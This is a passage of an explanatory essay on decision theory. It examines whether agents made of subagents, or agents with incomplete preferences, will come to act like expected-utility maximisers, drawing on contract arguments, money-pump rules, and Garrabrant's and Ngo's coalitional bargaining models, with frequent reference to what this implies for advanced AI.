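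To find the balance, we set both probabilities to 1 and check how often the system ends up in C. If C is more frequent than it was without the contract, we keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0 the system would end up in C less often than it originally did, so some value of p in between restores the original frequency. If C is less frequent, we keep p at 1 and lower q. We did this in the second pizza example, where accepting every swap cut the chance of anchovy from three quarters to one quarter, and lowering q to one third restored it. Once C is back at its original frequency, the contract only moves some probability from A to B, which the system already preferred.

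In a longer series of trades, moving from A to B may also change which states the system reaches later. Wentworth and Lorell expect those changes to be improvements too, as long as the members' scores for each state already account for the later states it can lead to.

The next step is to show that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. Start with each state in a set of its own. Merge two sets whenever the system has no preference between any member of one and any member of the other, and repeat until no more merges are possible. For any two remaining sets S and T, the system must prefer some state in one to some state in the other. Say it prefers s in S to t in T, and let s′ be another member of S.

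- The system must have a preference between s′ and t. Otherwise s′ would be a state with no preference relative to either s or t, although the system prefers s to t, and that is strong incompleteness.
- It cannot prefer t to s′. It would then prefer s to t and t to s′, and so by transitivity s to s′, but it has no preferences within a set.

It therefore prefers s′ to t. Repeating the argument shows that it prefers every state in S to every state in T. The sets form a single ranking, and each set's number in that ranking can serve as the utility of its members.

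The final step of the argument is that a system with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to change them, because it could gain by signing a contract. One contract may leave other gaps, but if there is any chance that strong incompleteness will remain, the subagents can amend the contract to do better in that case. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, and that a system allowed to make any contract will reach them unless bargaining breaks down.

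The proof gives an agent complete preferences and a utility function only over the options that its contracts cover. In the second pizza example, David gives up his veto in one draw out of three, and the pair then ranks all five pizzas. Otherwise the pair prefers anchovy to mushroom but still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. These preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, because they fit scores of 0 for cheese, 1 for mushroom, 2 for both pepperoni and anchovy, and 3 for sausage. But if someone adds a slightly larger pepperoni pizza to the menu, which both men like a little better than the ordinary one, the pair's preferences become strongly incomplete again and the two men need another contract.

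The proof also does not show that the merged system maximises expected utility. Its function ranks only states that are certain, so it does not determine how the system will choose between gambles. Maximising expected utility also requires the system to satisfy independence. When a reader asked about independence in the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth replied that he had not looked into it much.

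### Short-sighted trading and changing values

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. One is that David and John are short-sighted when they trade, vetoing any swap that makes the current pizza worse whatever it might lead to, yet they sign a contract for the sake of future trades. This combination does occur when something shapes a system's preferences in advance, as a designer, evolution or an AI's training process might. But Omohundro's argument is different, because in it the agent notices its own losses and repairs itself. If the agent also looks ahead while trading, the inconsistency disappears, but Thornley replies that such an agent can avoid dominated plans without filling the gaps in its preferences.

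Looking ahead also changes what the members should agree on. Suppose the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who will give a sausage pizza for a mushroom one. David and John will then both want mushroom, although neither likes it much, because they can trade it for sausage. Mushroom will become less useful for trading as time runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A fixed ranking of pizzas would soon be out of date, so the contract has to be a policy that responds to time and new information. Even if the merged agent has stable goals, an observer might see its preferences between pizzas change from hour to hour.

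### Members with different beliefs

The contract also depends on David and John agreeing about which offers are likely. Suppose instead that David expects to start with anchovy nine times in ten, while John thinks the odds are even. If p is the probability that John gives up his veto and q is the probability that David gives up his, David expects to gain 0.2p − 0.9q and John expects to gain q − 0.5p. David gains only if q is less than about 0.22p and John gains only if q is more than 0.5p, so no randomised contract of this kind can satisfy both.

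Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members who disagree could use bets or insurance instead. Critch and Russell (2017) work out such an agreement in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob share a robot that will give a cake to one of them or split it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

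A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot do this. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because half each scores 20 and a whole cake for one person scores 15. With more than two thirds of the weight on Alice, it gives her the cake whatever its colour. To follow the policy they both prefer, the robot must update the weights, multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what it has now seen. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become nine to one in Alice's favour, and the robot gives her the whole cake. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the robot maximises a fixed weighted sum, as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

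The robot is still a single maximiser in one sense. Critch and Russell prove that its policy is the best one for an imaginary problem in which a coin toss has settled whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utility function apply. But no ranking of ways to divide the cake can describe its goal, because its choice depends on a colour that neither owner cares about. Subagents with different beliefs can therefore merge, but their differences still affect what the merged agent does.

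### The cost of making and keeping a contract

Every swap the pizza contract adds leaves someone worse off when it happens. John loses a point when mushroom becomes anchovy, and David loses one when anchovy becomes pepperoni. Both gain on average only because they sign before they know which pizza they will have. Once they know, one of them would rather back out, so the contract must be binding. Critch and Russell's agreement has the same weakness, since it helps only if whoever loses the bet over the cake still honours it. Soares believes that agents with a good enough theory of choice would keep such promises without anyone enforcing them, but the proof does not establish this claim about how ideal agents reason.

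David and John must also agree on terms. Suppose they start with anchovy three times in four, and John always gives up his veto. David then gains as long as he gives up his own veto less than two thirds of the time, and John gains as long as David gives it up more than one sixth of the time. David wants a probability near the bottom of that range, and John wants one near the top. Soares accepts that their utility functions cannot determine which probability to choose, because the functions give no way to compare a point for David with a point for John. The members also need some shared idea of what is fair.

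If neither knows how much the other likes anchovy, each has a reason to exaggerate what he is giving up. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* connected this to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics, which concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. Under broad conditions, no trading rules can guarantee that they will make every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises them. The reader thought that contracts which disclose private information only under agreed conditions might avoid this problem, but would probably take a lot of resources. Another reader pointed out that the members might dislike making deals, and so might prefer to leave their preferences incomplete.

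Some contracts are worthless because the swaps they cover will never be on offer. One reader gave the example of two people with preferences about states in which one of them, David, is dead. A contract might promise gains on average if the pair could pass through a state in which David is dead and later reach one in which he is alive, but nobody can offer that trade. Another reader suggested that they could trade earlier, while a death was only planned for the next day. Wentworth accepts that the argument gives a weaker result where a trade has no chance of happening. The system could add the missing preference, but it would be indifferent about doing so. An agent that will get few kinds of offer therefore has less reason to complete its preferences than one that expects to trade almost anything for anything else.

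### Why real markets leave gains untaken

Wentworth and Lorell's alternative title for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". In a complete market, people can trade claims on every possible event, such as insurance against a fall in their wages. Economists can construct a representative agent for such a market, though its utility function depends on who owned what at the start. Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell ask why those economists are not rich, since an intermediary could profit from any gaps in a market's preferences by arranging contracts that fill them and charging a fee. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see, and marketing them.

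There is some evidence that the gaps are real. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) describes a model economy with incomplete capital markets, in which people differ and cannot freely vary their working hours. To produce the same totals for employment, consumption and wages, a single household would need a utility function that either changed over time or was not concave, meaning that extra consumption or leisure would not always matter less the more the household already had. Economists often find the same oddities when they fit a single household to US data. This suggests that missing contracts are part of the reason the American economy does not behave like one sensible agent. Because the model also restricts working hours, it cannot show how large a part.

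Jackson and Yariv's proof rules out only one narrow kind of representative agent, so it does not conflict with Soares's claim. Jackson and Yariv also note that, when people's utility functions are concave, any allocation with no mutual gains left to make maximises some weighted sum of those functions. That sum depends on who gets what, as Soares wanted. Two readers of *Why Not Subagents?* searched the economics literature for a proof that markets have no utility function of any kind, and found nothing general enough.

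Wentworth does not think that every possible gain is made in real markets. He told another reader that Renaissance, a trading firm, makes far more money than its staff and capital could earn elsewhere, which would be impossible in a perfectly efficient market. He still considers efficiency a good approximation for many purposes. He would like to know whether competition has already led to enough of the right trades for markets to behave roughly like a single maximiser.

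Soares concedes that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. In his dialogue, Wentworth remarks that no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy. Soares agrees, but says it is no coincidence that artificial intelligence threatens human survival and pancreases do not. His prediction is about systems whose parts can recognise the gains they are missing and commit to a deal. People in markets can often see the gain, but they cannot always trust each other to keep promises or be truthful about what they want. For an AI made of subagents, the prediction depends on whether its parts can overcome those two obstacles more easily than people can.

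## How an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses

The contract argument applies to an agent that trades short-sightedly. An agent that can see several offers ahead could keep its preferential gaps and choose a better plan. Thornley thinks a simple rule would protect it, and Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal proof for a more general rule. Gustafsson, their main opponent, argues that an agent has no rational reason to follow such rules.

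### A money pump with two steps

The simplest money pump against preferential gaps comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and it needs only three options. Let A be the Fabergé egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows that it will face these choices:

1. It can keep A, which ends the trading, or swap A for B.
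2. If it swapped, it can keep B or swap B for A−.

Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it might accept both. It would then have only the egg, although it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

This pump is weaker than the one against the diner with cyclic tastes, who preferred each new slice to the one before. Here the agent's preferences allow it to take the loss, but it could just as well keep A or stop at B. Philosophers call such a pump non-forcing. A swindler also can't rely on it for a profit, and may only end up exchanging an album for an egg and a dollar.

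### Thornley's rule

Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option if it has already turned down one that it strictly prefers. An agent that swaps A for B has turned down A, which it prefers to A−, so it keeps B rather than swapping it for A−.

The rule adds no ranking between the egg and the album, because the agent can still end up with either A or B. It also lets the agent take gains that a veto committee would miss. Suppose the last swap offered the egg with two dollars instead of the egg alone. The committee would refuse to swap A for B and so never reach that offer, but Thornley's agent can accept both swaps and gain a dollar.

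According to Thornley, this rule makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. One might worry that it would sometimes force the agent to take something it likes less than another option in front of it. He proves that this cannot happen, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades are coming.
- The agent can predict what it would choose later and take that into account now, a method known as backward induction.

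Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would force it to act against a strict preference only if it forbade Y while the agent strictly preferred Y to Z. But the rule forbids Y only if the agent strictly prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent must then strictly prefer X to Z as well, so it ranks both remaining options below X. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X, so the problem never arises. Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger sets of options.

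If the agent does not know what is coming, Thornley would blame any loss on its ignorance, not its preferences. But the rule can then also forbid every option. Suppose the agent gives up A for the album, and the album then gets lost in the post. The agent can now have either the egg alone or nothing. It prefers A to both, so the rule forbids both. An agent in an uncertain world needs a rule that still permits at least one option after bad luck.

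### Gustafsson's case for completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump does not prove that rationality requires completeness. But he rejects the idea that an agent should avoid the loss by remembering what it turned down. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Once the agent has given up A, A no longer affects which choices are rational, and since the agent has no preference between A− and B, taking A− is not irrational.

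Still, Gustafsson considers it irrational to end up with A− when A was available, and thinks at least one of the agent's choices must have been irrational. The only remaining candidate is the swap of A for B. He also holds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the swap was irrational even if the agent then keeps B. An agent with preferential gaps must therefore not give up an option for a later choice that might leave it worse off and cannot leave it with anything it prefers to that option.

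This caution protects the agent from the two-step pump, but exposes it to a longer one. Let A now be the egg with two dollars and B the album with one dollar, and let each minus sign take away a dollar. The agent has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. It starts with A and receives up to four offers. Accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing all four leaves it with A. To see what a cautious agent will do, we have to work backwards from the last offer:

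| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What the cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B− | A | Either |
| Third | B | A or B− | Accepts, because refusing might leave it with B− |
| Second | A−− | B | Either |
| First | A− | A−− or B | Accepts, because refusing might leave it with A−− |

The agent accepts the first offer and pays a dollar, although it could have refused every offer and kept A. The pump is forcing because the agent's caution required it to accept. Gustafsson adds that repeating the scheme could make the agent pay a large sum at the start.

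An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids this loss. By the second offer it has already turned down A−, so it won't take A−−, and by the fourth it has already turned down B, so it won't take B−. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. The agent prefers A to A− and does not rank B below A−, so even by Gustafsson's own cautious reasoning it should refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson's argument depends on Decision-Tree Separability, one of the ten premises he lists. The principle is plausible as a warning against letting sunk costs influence a choice, but Thornley's agent does not treat the lost option as if it still had value. It uses its memory only to choose between options that it does not rank, and it relied on doing so when it made its plan.

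The principle matters even less to the argument about AI. Thornley points out that Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI will do. An AI that keeps a record of its past choices can consult it with very little computation. If the pressure on an AI is to avoid losses, that pressure gives it no reason to stop consulting the record.

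The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection to Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences, but the objection is weaker there. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson sets up a series of offers in which the agent can keep A only by choosing it over C at the last step. The agent must therefore either act against its strict preference for C over A or pay to avoid that choice. An agent with preferential gaps does not face this dilemma.

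### Petersen's rule and theorem

Petersen sets a higher standard than immunity to forcing pumps. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. To meet this standard, he adapts a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first crosses out every option that it likes less than another. It then crosses out any option that it values exactly as much as one already crossed out, and repeats this second step until it can cross out no more.

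Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation it might meet. At each point the agent keeps only the plans that Bradley's rule allows among those still open to it. If several remain, it drops any plan that was less choiceworthy than another remaining plan at an earlier point. In Chang's pump, an agent holding B finds both B and A− acceptable. But when A was still available, B was acceptable and A− was not, so the agent keeps B. The agent uses these earlier comparisons only to choose among plans that Bradley's rule still allows, so they never require it to act against a preference.

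Petersen's main result is that an agent that follows this rule is consistent over time. A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and if the rest of a plan is acceptable later, the whole plan was acceptable at the start. The agent therefore never carries out a plan when it preferred another available plan. The result assumes that the agent's preferences do not change. They need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference.

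The theorem also covers decisions that involve chance. Petersen gives the agent one set of probabilities and a set of utility functions, as in the committee models. How far the guarantee extends depends on how the agent plans:

- An agent that makes a new plan at every step is invulnerable if the probability of an event never depends on what the agent intends to do after it.
- An agent that uses backward induction does not need that condition. It remains invulnerable even if, for example, someone predicts its later choices and acts on the prediction.
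- An agent that makes one plan and sticks to it is invulnerable almost by definition.

None of this protects the agent from bad luck, but the agent still knows what to do when it happens. If the album might get lost, the agent could plan to swap A for the album and take the egg alone if the album never arrives. If that plan was acceptable at the start, the agent can follow it to the end, even though it once turned down the egg with a dollar.

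Comparing plans by expected value under every utility function is open to dispute. Suppose one of an agent's functions counts apples and the other counts oranges. A coin flip between three apples and three oranges has an expected value of 1.5 under each function, while getting one apple and one orange for certain has a value of 1 under each. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to one of each fruit, even though it prefers neither three apples nor three oranges to one of each.

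A principle called Negative Dominance rules this out. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, and proposes giving up independence. Neither Petersen's proofs for uncertain decisions nor the contract argument for a single agent would automatically carry over to an agent that gave it up.

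### Whether past choices narrow later ones

Avoiding losses would matter less if the agent ended up acting as though it had complete preferences anyway. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. Each choice the agent makes might limit its later choices, until only one ranking fits its behaviour. In Chang's pump, for example, an agent that has swapped A for B will always refuse to swap B for A−, even though it has a preferential gap between the two options.

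Petersen and Eric Chen reply that, for an agent that knows which choices lie ahead, the set of acceptable outcomes has not narrowed. The agent was free to aim for A or B from the start, and A− was never acceptable. They compare the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water placed in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will stop, but it chose the direction arbitrarily. Petersen acknowledges that this is an argument about how to describe the agent, not a theorem.

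An observer who sees enough choices can still detect the gap by checking whether an extra dollar changes what the agent will take. An agent that will take either the egg with two dollars or the album may still take either when the album comes with a dollar.

Surprises are harder to handle. Suppose the agent takes B, believing its choice between A and B is final, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. If it always refuses, to avoid ending up with something worse than A, it acts as if it ranked B above A−. Petersen accepts that this is a form of narrowing, and proves limits on it for decisions that involve no chance events. When a surprise reveals only new ways to reach options the agent already knew about, no narrowing occurs.

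When new options do appear, Petersen's limit depends on whether all the options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If they can, the agent's choice between the best options of the different classes stays open however many decisions it faces.

Many ordinary gaps do not allow such a sorting. An agent that cannot rank the egg and the album might still take the egg with a million dollars over the album. It could then compare the egg and the million with either the album or the egg alone, but it still could not compare the album with the egg, so the three options cannot be divided into classes. David and John's pizzas cannot be sorted either, since both men like sausage best and so the pair can compare it with every other pizza. The limit suits an agent whose gaps remain however much one option is improved.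 Someone might build such an agent on purpose, as in some designs for AI that accepts shutdown.

### The pizza case, planned in advance

David and John's pizza problem with even odds shows what planning ahead can do. Their one offer will be to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, depending on which pizza they start with. If we treat the pair as a single agent with two utility functions, it has four plans:

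| Plan | David | John | Best when David's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 | Between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Accept only mushroom → anchovy | 3 | 1 | 2/3 or more |
| Accept only anchovy → pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1/3 or less |
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 | Never |

Of the four possible plans, the only dominated one is to refuse both swaps, and the short-sighted pair in the contract argument follows it. Petersen's agent compares whole plans at the start and always rejects that one. It can follow any of the other three without changing its preferences or signing a contract. Petersen therefore asked Wentworth for an example of a commitment that the agent, rather than its subagents, would strictly prefer to what it was already going to do.

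The agent may also need to randomise, as the contract did when the pair started with anchovy three times in four. In that case, none of the other three plans in the table is better for both men than refusing both swaps, so a planner can avoid the loss only if it has a source of randomness, such as a die.

Even at 50-50 odds, the refusal counts as a loss only if we assume that plans should be compared by their overall chances of yielding each pizza. If the pair starts with mushroom, refusing leaves it with mushroom and accepting gives it anchovy, and it does not rank those two. If it starts with anchovy, refusing leaves it with anchovy and accepting gives it pepperoni, and it does not rank those two either. So refusing never leaves the pair with a pizza that it ranks below the one it would have had by accepting. Accepting looks better on overall chances because both plans give a half chance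 of anchovy, and accepting replaces a half chance of mushroom with a half chance of pepperoni.

Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent must prefer the gamble with the better overall chances. The rival view, Statewise Maximality, allows an agent to have no preference against a gamble that is certain not to give it a worse result. On that view, a single agent with these preferences makes no mistake by refusing both swaps. Two real people would still have a reason to sign the contract, because each expects to gain half a point.

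Each of the three surviving plans in the table has the highest weighted sum of the two men's scores for some weight between 0 and 1 on David's score, with the rest on John's. Someone who watched the agent make only this decision could not tell it apart from an expected utility maximiser with that weight. The two sides still disagree about whether the agent must keep the same weight from one decision to the next.

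Suppose the pair knows it will face the same problem again next week, and that the scores from the two weeks add up. If it accepts only mushroom → anchovy this week and only anchovy → pepperoni next week, it expects a total of 4.5 for David and 3.5 for John. Accepting every swap in both weeks would give them 5 and 4, so the mixed plan is dominated. The pair would choose the mixed plan only if it gave David a high weight this week and a low one next week. So an agent has to use the same weight for all the decisions it can foresee if it is to avoid dominated plans. Petersen's rule ensures that it does, but does not determine which weight it uses.

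If the pair did not expect the second week, this reason no longer applies. The pair could not have planned its first choice around a second one it did not know about, so it can favour David one week and John the next without having passed up a better plan it knew was available.

### Small decision trees and a larger world

Wentworth was not convinced by counterexamples with two or three choices. He suspected that small decision trees rest on a hidden assumption that any trade left out has no chance of happening. He expected such counterexamples to matter much less in a world with many more opportunities to trade.

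Petersen answers that his theorem assumes nothing about the size or complexity of the tree. The rule protects the agent as long as some tree represents its situation correctly. An agent that is badly wrong about what lies ahead will sometimes make poor choices, but so will an agent with complete preferences and the same mistaken beliefs.

This is a good answer to the charge that an agent with preferential gaps must suffer losses in a larger world, but the size of the world still affects how the agent behaves. The second week of pizza ruled out a combination of choices that would have been acceptable if each week had stood alone, and every further decision the agent foresees can rule out more combinations. If the agent could foresee its whole future and randomise freely, any undominated plan would maximise a single weighted sum of its utilities throughout.

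Wentworth made a similar objection in the comments under Petersen's post. He thought that under the rule, the agent does all its narrowing at the first moment, when it picks a plan, and from then on acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that several plans were acceptable and none was mandatory, so the agent's preferences are still incomplete. He is right about the preferences, but people affected by the AI will care more about what it does after it has picked a plan.

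Wentworth and Petersen came close to agreeing on a test. Wentworth wants to know whether the gaps in an agent's preferences still show in its behaviour. An agent with a lasting gap between two outcomes would refuse to pay to switch from either one to the other, but would still pay to improve each. His main question is whether a capable agent following Petersen's rule would keep behaving this way in a rich environment.

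Petersen's proofs do not yet establish whether an agent with incomplete preferences would still refuse to pay for a switch in either direction after a long series of choices. His limits on narrowing cover surprises but not chance events, and the limit for new options also requires the sorting into classes that many ordinary gaps do not allow. A theorem that covered surprises and chance events together, for gaps that a large enough improvement can bridge, would settle much of the dispute. If the agent still refused under those conditions, avoiding losses would give an AI no reason to act like a maximiser. Wentworth would be right about the behaviour if the refusals died out as the choices added up, even though the agent's preferences had never changed.

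## Coalitions that keep their members' interests separate

A coalitional agent is made up of subagents that keep their separate interests and cooperate and compete under a decision procedure they have agreed on. They do not have to settle how much weight each of them gets, as they would if they merged into one maximiser. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this model in *Coalitional agency* (2024) and developed it further in 2025. It is broader than a veto committee because the members can vote, bid or take turns as well as block decisions.

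Ngo's examples include the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power, and a person who respects the wishes of their younger selves. In such a coalition, an unsophisticated member can keep influence it secured early, even after other members become much more capable. Ngo calls the idea speculative, and much of the work on it is criticism of the standard account of how agents merge.

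### Harsanyi's theorem and the shared cake

The standard account rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group maximises expected utility, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group's own preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights:

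W = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Ngo argues that in some cases no choice of weights is acceptable. Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so a tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. If they have ten cakes to share, they can form three kinds of maximiser:

- If Alice's weight is larger, it gives her all ten cakes.
- If Bob's weight is larger, it gives him all ten.
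- If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cakes.

Bob would refuse the first, and Alice would refuse the second. The third is fragile because an outsider could decide the whole division by offering the merged agent one extra crumb for giving Alice everything.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose between the first two. But an expected utility maximiser cannot prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is an average of the results' utilities. Alice and Bob might also want the merged agent to value fairness between them. If neither of them cares about fairness, no weighted sum of their utilities will include it.

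### Multiplying the members' expected shares

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on the theory of agents influenced Ngo, responds by rejecting the independence axiom, because he thinks a group should be able to commit itself to fairness. The usual objection, as *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* notes, is that the axiom conflicts with preferences that seem rational, such as those in the Allais paradox.

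In the simplest version of his proposal, the coalition multiplies its members' expected utilities instead of adding them. Suppose there is one cake, which nobody can divide, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it:

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the cake to Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Give the cake to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

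The coalition prefers the coin toss to either result. This violates independence, because an agent that satisfies the axiom and is indifferent between two results must also be indifferent between either result and a coin toss between them. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but the coalition still would not maximise expected utility, because the logarithm applies to each member's expected share rather than to the share the member ends up with.

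Economists know a version of this rule as the Nash bargaining solution. *Unpacking geometric rationality*, an explanation of Garrabrant's ideas, points out that the rule does not require a common unit of utility. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles every product, so the coalition's choice stays the same. But moving the zero point can change the choice. Suppose one policy gives the two members utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.45 each. The products are 0.16 and about 0.20, so the coalition prefers the second policy. If we add 1 to every utility, the products become 2.16 and about 2.10, and the coalition prefers the first.

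Nash's rule measures each member's gain or loss from what that member would get without a deal. It excludes any policy that leaves a member worse off than that, since the product of two losses would be positive. With three or more members, the right baseline is less clear, because two of them could make a deal without the rest.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either, and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. With some illustrative figures:

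| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. With the offer pending, they plan to move to California if it comes, and must choose a fallback. If the fallback is Atlanta, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, for a product of about 18. If it is Boston, they expect 2 and 8.6, for a product of about 17. They therefore choose Atlanta, the fallback Alice prefers, because Bob does so well if the offer comes.

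One reader objected that the couple can have an ordinary utility function if we include the job offer in the description of each outcome. "Atlanta after a failed offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" are then different outcomes, which the couple can value differently. But the couple's choice also depends on how likely the offer was. If its chance had been only 5%, the products would have been about 4.3 with Atlanta as the fallback and 6.7 with Boston, so the couple would have chosen Boston. The description of each outcome would therefore also have to include how likely the offer had been, and a utility function over such outcomes could fit almost any behaviour.

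Another reader thought that Bob should get his preferred city and compensate Alice. Garrabrant agrees that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other afterwards. He chose a large decision because it isn't obvious that any payment would make up for losing it.

### Keeping the deal after the toss

Suppose the coin has landed and Alice has won the cake. Bob gets nothing if he keeps the deal but expects half a cake if they toss again, so he wants another toss. A coalition that recalculated its products at this point would also choose to toss again, because giving Alice the cake now scores 0 and a new toss scores 0.25. The same would be true after every toss, so the coalition would never hand over the cake.

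The couple face the same problem when the offer falls through. A new calculation favours Boston by 6 to 3. If they act on it, a swindler can charge them a penny to make Atlanta the fallback and another to switch back to Boston after the offer fails. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats pumps of this kind as compelling reasons to obey independence.

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable. To avoid exploitation, according to *Unpacking geometric rationality*, the agent has to keep track of the policy it is carrying out. For example, a couple who remember why they chose Atlanta will refuse to pay for Boston. Thornley's rule similarly protects an agent with incomplete preferences by using a record of its past choices.

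Bob can remember the deal and still want to break it, so memory alone does not protect a coalition. A binding commitment would solve this. If Alice and Bob give the cake to a machine that awards it according to the coin flip, each has an even chance of getting it, and Bob's later wishes do not affect the outcome.

Subagents inside a single mind may have no such machine. Ngo suggests they could rely on loyalty between earlier and later versions of the agent, because if I break my past self's commitments, my future self may break mine. This gives Bob a reason to keep his word if he expects many more deals, but not if this is the last cake. Ngo hopes many agents would converge on keeping commitments for this reason, but has not shown that they would.

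### The case for an ordinary maximiser

Some readers thought Ngo had been unfair to the maximiser with equal weights, which is indifferent between Alice and Bob only if cakes cost the same for both. Suppose they have a budget of 10, and a cake costs 1 for one of them and 1.25 for the other, with each equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the money equally, the cheaper member gets 5 cakes and the other gets 4, so before they know who is cheaper, each expects 4.5. A maximiser with equal weights spends the whole budget on 10 cakes for the cheaper member, so each expects 5 and should prefer it to the equal split.

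Garrabrant's rule gives the same answer if the coalition applies it before the costs are known, since spending all the money on one member then scores 5 × 5 = 25 and an equal split scores 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. If the coalition applies the rule after the costs are known, an equal split scores 5 × 4 = 20 and spending all the money on one member scores 0. So the rule's answer depends on when the members make their agreement.

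The all-or-nothing divisions also depend on Alice and Bob valuing cake linearly. Suppose instead each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get. With equal weights, a maximiser then splits ten cakes evenly, because √5 + √5 is about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person yields a total of about 3.2. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets eight cakes and he gets two.

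A more general objection is that any merger worth making produces a maximiser. Two AIs should reject a deal if another is better for both, so they will choose one on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain without the other losing. If they can randomise between policies, the possible pairs of expected utilities form a convex region, and every point on its frontier maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. Critch and Russell prove this as a step towards their own theorem. Only one deal maximises a given weighted sum where the frontier is curved, as in the square-root example. If the frontier is flat, as with linear utilities, many deals can tie, and the AIs can draw lots to decide which maximiser to become.

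Drawing lots matters most when the goals are all-or-nothing. Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. If they work together, they can have either a 49% chance of achieving the first goal or a 51% chance of achieving the second. A maximiser that gives equal weight to both goals will always make staples, so the paperclip AI will not agree to build it. If they instead toss a coin and build a maximiser for the winner's goal, each has about a one-in-four chance of success.

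Ngo accepts that equal weights work well when bargaining is ideal, but gives three ways in which small departures from the ideal can ruin the deal:

- *Lying.* Members have a reason to misreport their costs. Ngo's example is a member who exaggerates how hard it is to provide cake for it, which might win it a larger weight. Once the weights are equal, the temptation is the opposite. If Bob's cakes cost 1.25 and nobody can check, he can claim that they cost 0.9, and get 8 cakes instead of none.
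- *Reneging.* When the costs become known, the member whose cakes cost 1.25 learns that it will get nothing. Its half of the money would have bought it 4 cakes, so it now wants to leave.
- *Unforeseen cases.* Alice's allies might start selling cheap pies to the coalition on condition that Alice eats them. A maximiser with equal weights would then spend Bob's share of the money on feeding Alice.

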